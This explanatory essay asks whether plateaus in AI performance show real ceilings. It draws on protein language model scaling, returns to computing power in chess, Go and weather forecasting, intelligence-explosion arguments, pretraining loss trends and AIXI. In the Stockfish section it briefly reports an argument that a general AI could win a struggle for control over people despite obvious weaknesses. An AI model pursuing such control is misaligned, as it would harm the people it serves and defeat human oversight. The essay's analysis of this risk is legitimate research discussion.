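| Model family | Better sizes (parameters) | Worse sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
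| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

The survey *protein lms* (arogozhnikov, 2026) cites an analysis by Pascal Notin in which model performance levels off after about 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. The decline is more revealing than the plateau, because a limit in the measurement or the task can stop scores from rising but does not explain why a larger model would do worse than a smaller one on the same test.

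Hou and colleagues traced the decline to how researchers read predictions out of the models. Larger models are better at guessing natural sequences, so they assign higher probabilities to the original amino acids. Suppose a protein has one position where mutations are harmful and another where they are mostly harmless. A medium-sized model might give the original amino acid a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.2 at the second. If it gives a particular replacement 0.005 at the first and 0.1 at the second, the log-ratio scores are −5.2 and −0.7, which separates the two positions. A larger model that gives the originals 0.99 and the replacements 0.0005 at both positions scores both mutations at −7.6.

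The same thing happens with PTEN, a protein that helps prevent cancer. About 20% of its mutations are clearly harmful in laboratory tests. The ESM2 model with 150 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth, while the models with 8 million and 15 billion parameters both stayed below 0.3. The smallest model scored most mutations as nearly harmless, and the largest scored most as harmful.

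Across 154 experiments, ESM2 models did best when they gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Among proteins in that range, models of all sizes performed about equally well. Hou and colleagues also note that when researchers train the models further on measured mutation effects, larger ones tend to do better. The larger models therefore seem to contain useful information that the usual score does not capture.

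Other researchers put more of the blame on the training data. *Protein Language Models* notes that scaling up makes sense only if sequence databases accurately reflect which proteins work well. *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution* (2026) adds that "working well" can mean different things. A mutation can make an enzyme more stable but less efficient, and a model can't tell from sequences alone which of the two a researcher wants. *AI for Biologists* (2026) predicts that biological models will gain more from new types of data and designs suited to them than from size alone.

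The design of the networks may contribute too. *From Words to Amino Acids* tested predictions taken from each layer of several models and found that in larger models, much of the useful computation happens in only some layers. One exception to the pattern is Ankh3. According to arogozhnikov, its 6-billion-parameter version does better overall than its 2-billion-parameter version, though on a limited set of tests.

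Adding more sequences has also had uneven results. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on the sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation fluctuated and never exceeded 0.38. It fell between 2018 and 2021, even though the database grew by a billion sequences.

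Laboratory measurements improved predictions much more. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 10% of the measured mutations in each experiment, using the language models' internal representation of each sequence, the correlation on the remaining mutations rose to 0.52. With 80%, it reached about 0.675. These figures overstate how well the approach would work on new parts of a protein, because different mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data. They still show that a correlation of at least 0.675 is possible despite noise in the measurements, well above the best result from sequences alone, 0.38.

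For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, more sequences did help. The correlation rose from about 0.25 for the early models to more than 0.6 for the later ones. Training on a single laboratory dataset gave about 0.6 with any of the models, which matched the improvement from roughly a decade of newly collected sequences. Training on two or three such datasets gave better predictions than any of the models did from sequences alone.

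## Diminishing returns to computing power and the effect of new methods

Protein language models gained little from a billion more sequences but a great deal from laboratory measurements. Chess, Go and weather forecasting show a similar contrast. With an existing method, each further gain takes more computing power than the last, while a new method can bring a large gain at once. A program's failure to improve with more computing power is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling until someone has tried other methods.

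### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured these diminishing returns. They collected records of programs' performance and the computing power they used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

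| Field | Data | Improvement per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 observations since 1990 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 programs | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 observations | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |

The fifth field was oil exploration, where only one of four companies, BP, left them with usable data.

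The early chess ratings come from games against people, and those after 2006 from games between programs. For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the number of handicap stones. The weather figures are average errors in forecasts of daily high and low temperatures by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. The error in forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

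Each gain of 242 Elo points takes ten times as much computing power as the last. Chess programs still improved by a steady 38 points a year because their developers used about 38% more computing power every year. At that pace, computing power grows tenfold in about seven years, which accounts for about 34 of the 38 points gained each year. If computing power stopped growing, the ratings would level off even with plenty of room left for improvement. Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields for this reason, as the price of computing power falls less quickly.

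The fits probably exaggerate the effect of computing power alone. Programmers found better algorithms over the same decades that hardware improved, and the fitted line attributes the gains from both to computing power. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the algorithms needed to use faster machines as part of computing power's contribution. They also point to engineers' experiments, such as NOAA's tests of whether a forecast improves when the computer runs for longer. Those tests show that computing power helps, but they don't show that a tenfold increase alone adds 242 Elo points.

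Matches between copies of one chess engine isolate the effect of computing power better. In an older test on the Stockfish wiki, a copy with 480 seconds per game beat a copy with 60 seconds by 218 Elo, or about 241 Elo for a tenfold increase in time. This is close to the historical figure partly by luck, because the wiki's results for faster games, starting from 10 seconds, imply more than 400. A single engine therefore gains less from each further tenfold increase in time, though draws between strong players account for some of this.

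The protein figure is the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but found computing power figures for only five programs, and the figure for the first AlphaFold was a rough estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 11 points. The trend also can't continue for long, because a program that scores 90 would pass the maximum of 100 after a thirtyfold increase in computing power.

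### Felten's argument and the choice of scale

In January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten used the history of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The mathematician I. J. Good had written that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an explosion of intelligence would "unquestionably" follow. Felten pointed out that computer chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential improvement in the designer brings only linear improvement in its designs.

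In Felten's model, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time T, it grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know. He thought that anyone predicting an intelligence explosion had to explain why it would work differently.

Readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that one can exponentiate every Elo rating without changing the predictions, because the new scale predicts results from the ratio of two ratings where Elo uses their difference. On the new scale, the same chess history is exponential growth. He still preferred Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and used equal 200-point steps to divide human players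 into classes. A commenter replied that games can only rank players, so the growth of any numerical rating is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly.

The choice of scale can decide whether there is an explosion at all. If I is a machine's current intelligence and its rate of improvement depends on I, the outcomes include these:

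| Rate of improvement proportional to | Growth over a time t |
|---|---|
| log I | about t log t |
| I^0.6 | eventually about t^2.5 |
| I | exponential |
| I^1.3 | infinite after a finite time |

On the exponentiated scale, the historical gains in chess correspond to an exponent of roughly 0.6, and the gains in the Hex experiment to roughly 1.3. The chess record doesn't show which row applies to the design of AI systems, because that depends on how much faster research goes when a more capable system does it, which game ratings don't measure. Felten's argument therefore refutes the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but it doesn't make one unlikely.

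Felten also predicted that chess ratings would flatten within a few years. At the time, Regan estimated that perfect play would rate about 3,600, and Felten thought AlphaZero might already be near 3,500. Stockfish has since passed 3,600 and is still improving, but draws have narrowed its lead in games from balanced openings, much as Felten expected.

### A game of random numbers

In a toy model, the same progress can look proportional, logarithmic or almost finished. Jones proposed the model to explain his finding in Hex that a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the player with the highest number wins.

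Suppose two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two games in three. With a draws against b, the first player's chance of winning is a/(a + b), and the odds are a to b. If the number of draws represents computing power, strength measured by odds is proportional to computing power, with no diminishing returns.

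A lead in Elo points is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning. A player with 1,000 draws is a ten-to-one favourite against a player with 100, which is a lead of 400 points. A player with 10,000 draws leads the player with 1,000 by another 400. Each extra unit of computing power in the second step therefore adds about a tenth as many Elo points as in the first.

If players draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and the highest number wins, the best of 100 draws averages about 0.990, the best of 1,000 about 0.999 and the best of 10,000 about 0.9999. A player with 100 draws therefore averages within 1% of the maximum but loses 99 games in 100 to a player with 10,000. If the number were instead the share of patients that a treatment cures, the same 1% would help at most one patient in a hundred.

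The model has a real ceiling if the players instead draw whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and split the point when they tie. A player with 10,000 draws almost always finds 1,000, so even an opponent with a million draws can usually only tie. Giving one player ten times as many draws still adds nearly 400 Elo when both have few, but almost nothing when both have many.

Real programs gain strength from computing power at different rates. If a tenfold increase brings c Elo points, it multiplies the odds of winning by 10^(c/400), so strength is proportional to computing power raised to the power c/400. For the historical chess programs, the exponent is 242/400, or about 0.6. A program with ten times its opponent's computing power is then a four-to-one favourite, compared with ten to one in the toy model. In Hex, 510 points per tenfold increase give an exponent of about 1.3 and odds of nearly nineteen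 to one. At that rate, a program with twice its opponent's computing power would win about 71% of games, slightly more than Jones's two in three.

### Scaling laws for self-taught game programs

Neumann and Gros (2022) measured these exponents in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained programs like AlphaZero on Connect Four, in which players drop counters into an upright grid and try to line up four, and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five and also rotate a quarter of the board each turn. The networks had between 4 and 256 neurons per layer. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times and rated about 2,000 versions of the programs by having them play each other.

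The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo for a tenfold increase, which is close to the historical figures for chess and Go. Ratings also rose with network size, and the exponents were 0.88 and 0.87 when the programs trained for long enough. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex gave such a high exponent. The cause could be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

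The programs' ratings kept rising in straight lines until their play was almost perfect, and then the gains stopped abruptly. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a solver that plays perfectly. The gains in Hex ended the same way. Steady gains are therefore no evidence that much room for improvement remains.

A single training run can mislead in the opposite direction, because each network improves quickly at first and then slowly. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed amount of computing power is to train a larger network and stop long before it levels off. AlphaGo Zero improved little during the long final stretch of its training, possibly because its network was too small. If the pattern from the small games held in Go, a network up to 100 times larger could have reached a higher rating with the same training. Neumann and Gros warn that the pattern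 may not hold, because Go is a much bigger game and AlphaGo Zero used a different type of network.

Neumann and Gros later trained similar programs on checkers and on Oware, a West African game in which players capture seeds (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). In both games, the programs' ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell.

Their explanation is that players of checkers and Oware remove pieces as they go, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which the program sees repeatedly in training. The large Oware networks learned these endings well but lost some of their knowledge of openings. The loss mattered more than the gain, because the program can solve simple endings by searching ahead, while openings require judgment. The largest network got better at judging early positions at first, then worse as training went on.

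The decline in Oware comes from a limit of the method, because programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. Neumann and Gros couldn't prevent it just by leaving late positions out of the training, so those positions are probably only part of the explanation. They also found the evidence for this explanation harder to see in checkers.

### Telling rising costs from a ceiling

Thompson and colleagues fitted their weather data in two ways, and the results show how hard it can be to tell an expensive climb from an approaching limit. In the first version, every tenfold increase in computing power takes a third of a degree off the error. In the second, it takes off about 8% of whatever error is left. The fits explain 94% and 92% of the variation, so the records barely distinguish them, but their predictions for larger computers differ widely:

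| Computing power (billions of operations per second) | Error if each step removes 0.33 °F | Error if each step removes 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 °F | 5.0 °F |
| 10³ | 4.0 °F | 3.9 °F |
| 10⁶ | 3.0 °F | 3.1 °F |
| 10⁹ | 2.0 °F | 2.4 °F |
| 10¹² | 1.0 °F | 1.9 °F |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.1 °F | 1.5 °F |

The records end near the third row. The first version can't hold forever because it would soon predict errors below zero. In the second, errors get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. Chaos in the atmosphere limits how far errors can fall, and neither version includes that limit.

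A curve with a floor has the form

L = F + A × C^(−b)

where L is the error, C is the computing power, F is the floor, and A and b are constants that describe the part above the floor. Without a floor, F is zero.

Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error of each of two programs from 1.00 to 0.90. The first program's error has no floor and falls by 10% with each tenfold increase. The second program's error has a floor of 0.50, and the part above the floor falls by 20% each time. After the next tenfold increase, their errors are 0.81 and 0.82, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. After eight more tenfold increases, they are 0.35 and 0.55.

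In principle, three errors measured at equal multiplications of computing power are enough to calculate the floor:

F = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

For measurements of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82, this gives 0.50. Changing the last measurement by 0.005 changes the result to 0.33 or 0.60. A reliable estimate requires precise measurements over many tenfold increases in computing power, with the rest of the method unchanged. Developers rarely provide such measurements, because they usually improve their methods whenever they buy more computing power.

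An independent measurement of the limit, such as the one a perfect solver provides in Connect Four, is more convincing than a fitted curve, because a limit inferred only from a curve describes one method.

### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

In the Stockfish wiki's tournament between older versions, Stockfish 11 gained about 32 Elo over version 10 from unbalanced openings, and Stockfish 12 gained about 174 over version 11. Version 12 was the first to evaluate positions with a neural network. Earlier versions used rules written and tuned by programmers. The jump also appears with balanced openings, where gains of 31 and 24 Elo were followed by gains of 217 and 174.

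A gain from a new method can be expressed as a multiple of computing power. At the tournament's very fast speed, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 40 Elo to Stockfish 11. By that measure, the upgrade to version 12 was worth about as much as doubling or tripling the thinking time. The multiple may be higher in slower games, where extra time adds fewer points.

Better search methods have also saved computing power. To look 49 half-moves ahead from the starting position, Stockfish 10 has to examine about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Newer versions skip more moves, however, so searching to the same depth doesn't mean searching equally well. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment on the combined effect of such improvements, which found that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop processor would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before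 Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

The new evaluation also made an older aid less useful. Complete tables of endgames with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 12 and 3 to Stockfish 15. The tables were as accurate as before, so the gains from one resource can shrink because another already provides the same benefit.

### AI weather models

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Thompson and colleagues note that halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions requires about eight times as much computation. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide, with more vertical levels and variables, which would take about 2,000 times as much computation. AI weather models avoid most of this calculation. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere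 leads to the next, then produce a forecast in a small number of steps.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs the leading physics-based model, put an AI model into routine service in February 2025. The centre reported that the AI model beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. During that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model also predicted storm tracks better than the main physics-based models.

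The historical trend suggested that a noticeably better forecast would require many times more computing power, but AI models produced one with a small fraction of what physics-based models use. This comparison covers only running the models, and training them takes computing power too. AI models also learn from records of past weather that physics-based models helped to reconstruct, and they usually start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system produces, so they have not made the older models unnecessary.

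### Pretraining loss in language models

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower losses are better, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 50%.

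In November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures going back to its 2022 model, GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should use loss as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

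Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

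The slow period was probably even slower than the first line suggests. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, as much as that line changes in three and a half years. Anyone watching OpenAI's loss in 2025 would have had good reason to think pretraining had plateaued.

The break may reflect OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it previously couldn't. If gw is right, the plateau came from one company's difficulties, and the steep fall should slow when the backlog runs out.

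Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. That plot could show whether the recent models lie further along the old curve, because OpenAI used more computing power, or below it, because OpenAI found better methods. The lines that Cotra and colleagues fitted can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only how the loss changed over time.

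Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better models, using small models. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, their largest scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The proportions may differ in leading models, which use far more computation.

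Loss also omits much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss curve of his company, Anthropic, but noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

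Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in downloadable reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, newer ones still improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. So even if loss stopped falling, these models would probably keep improving for a while at about half the usual speed.

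Progress on loss and on capability has also sped up at different times, so neither measure alone would have shown when language models were on a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but two broad capability indexes stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. Neumann and Gros had seen a similar mismatch in board games, where a network's prediction errors were a poor guide to how its rating would grow.

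### Plateaus that last

These examples of new methods may make plateaus seem more likely to break than they are. People discuss AlphaFold2 and neural evaluation because each ended a plateau, and they have less reason to discuss plateaus that continue. Suppose that only one plateau in five ever breaks, and that people remember 90% of those that break but only 10% of those that last. Out of 100 plateaus, they would remember 18 that broke and 8 that lasted, and would conclude that about 70% break.

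Thompson and colleagues' selection of fields may have a similar bias. The researchers cite the enormous sums that developers spent as evidence that computing power improves performance. But developers keep spending where more computing power helps, so fields where it didn't help are less likely to leave a long record to study.

The best protection against biased selection is to choose the plateaus before knowing how they end. CASP comes close, because it publishes disappointing results as well as good ones. In 2024, for example, it reported that deep learning had failed to beat traditional methods at predicting RNA structure. Spinner and colleagues trained protein language models on the sequences available in each year from 2011 to 2024, and found that the models did not get steadily better at predicting the effects of mutations as the collections became newer. Epoch AI's fourth measure,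 based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on such conditions.

Broken plateaus are easier to remember, so the examples can't show how often plateaus break. But one broken plateau is enough to show that flat scores don't prove a ceiling, and professional Go players had plateaued for decades before AlphaGo. A plateau is stronger evidence of a ceiling when people have tried harder to escape it. If hundreds of teams have tried unrelated methods for twenty years without success, that is much better evidence than two slow years at one company.

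## From limits on single tasks to limits on general intelligence

Even if chess, Go and protein structure prediction had all reached true ceilings, a limit on general intelligence would follow only if these tasks were representative of all others. The inference is strongest if their plateaus share a cause, because a cause that affects several unrelated tasks may well affect others.

### The case for generalising

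Chess, a two-player game with no hidden information, has little in common with protein folding, a chemical process, yet in both the usual score once rose steeply and now barely moves. Further improvement also takes ever more computing power, at a similar rate in different games. In chess, Go, Connect Four and Pentago, each tenfold increase brought between 220 and 250 Elo points. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so even a player with complete knowledge of the game can't force a win against an opponent who makes no losing mistake.

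According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning at chess and no unstoppable attack. It controls the centre, guards its king and restricts the opponent's pieces, as people do, but more consistently. It still lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The essay predicts that a superintelligence designing fusion power plants would work in much the same way. It would start from known methods of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments well, but it would still have to wait for the results.

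The essay also estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2,500 should easily beat an AlphaZero that starts without its queen. At 200 Elo points per pawn, the missing queen would lower AlphaZero's strength from about 3,500 to about 1,500. This calculation is shaky because a pawn has no fixed Elo value, but any engine would lose if its handicap were large enough.

This is a good argument that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, but it doesn't establish how far short it would fall. A reader replied that the lesson changes if one extrapolates from noughts and crosses through chess to Go, because the richer games left more for machines to discover. Other evidence fits that reply. In Hex, larger boards had more headroom, and Go professionals changed their play considerably after AlphaGo. If most real problems are richer than Go, they may have more headroom too, although nobody has a way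 to measure the richness of both Go and medicine on the same scale.

The plateaus also have different causes. Draws compress chess ratings, experimental error probably caps the scores of typical proteins, and a shortage of data limits RNA prediction. Rising costs come closest to a common cause, but they slow progress without setting a maximum.

### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

A specialised program's limit may come from its design. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a position in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to break through. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White.

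Chess players call Black's defence a fortress when White has extra pieces but can't break through. Stockfish searches a limited number of moves ahead, and White still has the extra pieces in every position it reaches, so its evaluation of White's position stays high. The evaluation falls only when the search gets close to a draw under the 50-move rule. A person can rule out all of White's plans at once by noticing that none of them opens a path, however many moves White makes.

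The essay describes a similar problem in an online puzzle. After hours of analysis, its author and a friend concluded that a ten-move line led to a fortress and a draw. The engine's evaluation stayed above a draw until they played through its own moves, and then fell to one. The author no longer has the position, so nobody can check the story. Leela Chess Zero reportedly does no better with fortresses.

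A commenter explained that the weakness persists because Stockfish's developers accept changes that perform well in test games, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them. The weakness is therefore a method limit that the developers have chosen not to fix.

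A general reasoner could use Stockfish to calculate and a separate argument to recognise fortresses, so it would not be bound by the engine's limit. The practical gain might be small, because correspondence players already combine engines with human judgment and still draw almost every game.

The essay argues instead that a general AI system might defeat people in a struggle for control without being better than them at everything, just as Stockfish beats everyone despite errors that a beginner can spot.

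### A measure that covers every task

When a weak and a strong general reasoner both reach a task's ceiling, their scores no longer differ, so the task can't be used to tell which is stronger. For example, an attentive adult and a superintelligence can both play noughts and crosses perfectly, so their results are no guide to which is better at physics.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that covers all tasks a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a weighted sum:

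Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a set of rules that determines the agent's observation and reward after each action. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over every computable environment.

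Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that is perfect in the second and earns nothing in the others scores 0.25. Another agent is also perfect in the second but earns 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the third, for a total of 0.725. Both have reached the ceiling in the second environment, which fixes that term at 0.25, but the other two terms can add anything from 0 to 0.625.

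Because the total covers infinitely many environments, a single environment can add very little to it. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

No agent can score above 1, because the weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in any environment. This bound comes from how Legg and Hutter defined the scale, much as GDT_TS stops at 100. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter shows that a different scale can remove such a bound. If a chess program has intelligence I on a scale from 0 to 1, one could instead rate it at 1/(1 − I). Programs at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would then rate 10, 100 and 1,000, and a perfect program's rating would be infinite. Hutter finds the original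 scale more plausible for chess, but adds that among nearly optimal agents a tiny difference in Υ might decide which one prevails.

The weights could themselves produce a plateau. Because they add up to a finite total, a finite list of the simplest environments accounts for 99.9% of it. An agent that mastered that list could raise its score by less than 0.1% of the scale, even with infinitely many harder environments left to master. If developing a new medicine were one of those harder environments, a huge medical advance would barely change the score.

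The choice of weights is also disputed. They follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this principle as a basis for defining intelligence. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments, so changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. No algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

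### What AIXI implies for real machines

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. It starts by assuming the world could be any computable environment, and gives simpler ones higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation. It then works out the possible consequences of every action arbitrarily far ahead and takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

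AIXI achieves the maximum score on the measure, but that score is a weighted average across environments, so AIXI need not do best in every one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps each note by answering yes. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player would say yes again, but on the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Genewein and colleagues also note that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular test.

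AIXI can't exceed the ceiling of any task either. It couldn't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses or checkmate with a lone king. Task ceilings are therefore compatible with any level of general intelligence, including the highest possible.

No computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe programs that approach it as they get more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for successive gains of the same size. The theory doesn't establish how close a physical machine could come, or where people stand on the scale. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving goals, but writes that he "cannot rule it out."

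### Small gains and long tasks

Most valuable work takes many steps, so an improvement that looks negligible on one step can transform the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and it can't correct a mistake, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

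H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The model gives these results:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 |

Whether progress appears to plateau depends on the length of the task. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like saturation on a test of single steps, but it raises success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. The next tenfold cut in errors adds only nine percentage points over 100 steps, but it raises success over 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%.

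Real language models violate the model's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. Accuracy declined as the task went on, partly because the models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this by planting errors in the conversation history. Earlier errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering, and the best of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

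Making a task longer can also make its beginning harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. Raising an accuracy of 99.9% on short tasks to the thousandth power therefore doesn't reliably predict success on tasks a thousand times as long.

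METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that models fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. The horizon for 80% success would then be about a third of the horizon for 50%. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the suggestion and concluded that the failure rate falls during a task. Zhao proved that time-horizon curves can't establish a falling rate either, because tasks of unequal difficulty produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 0.1% risk. The average risk is about 5% at the first step. After 50 steps, nearly all the attempts that haven't failed are on easy tasks, so the average risk is 0.15%, even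 though the risk per step hasn't changed for any task.

Even a time horizon that grew without limit would provide little evidence about general intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it to the average time between a machine's failures, which goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%. The same progress looks like an explosion when measured by time horizon and a plateau when measured by reliability. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but another system might still solve much harder problems with less computing power.

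### How wide the human range is

If human ability is close to the top of what is possible, we would expect superhuman programs to plateau roughly as they have. The history of how machines passed people may seem to offer a clue. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov (Grace 2015, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*), and backgammon programs took about two.

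This surprised anyone who accepted an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that the gap in intelligence between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, so AI should cross the human range almost overnight. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, written by Scott Alexander in 2017, tries to reconcile this argument with Grace's data.

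One possible explanation is that people play chess with brains built for other purposes. Alexander compares a weak player to a child with a powerful gaming computer who can only do arithmetic by building a calculator inside Minecraft. In that case, weak players would use very little of their brains' power and the best would use much more, so the human range in chess would be unusually wide. Alexander doubts that this is the full explanation, because self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst and best human drivers, and driving uses vision and movement, which brains handle well. Another possibility is that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their overall performance stays in the human range for years.

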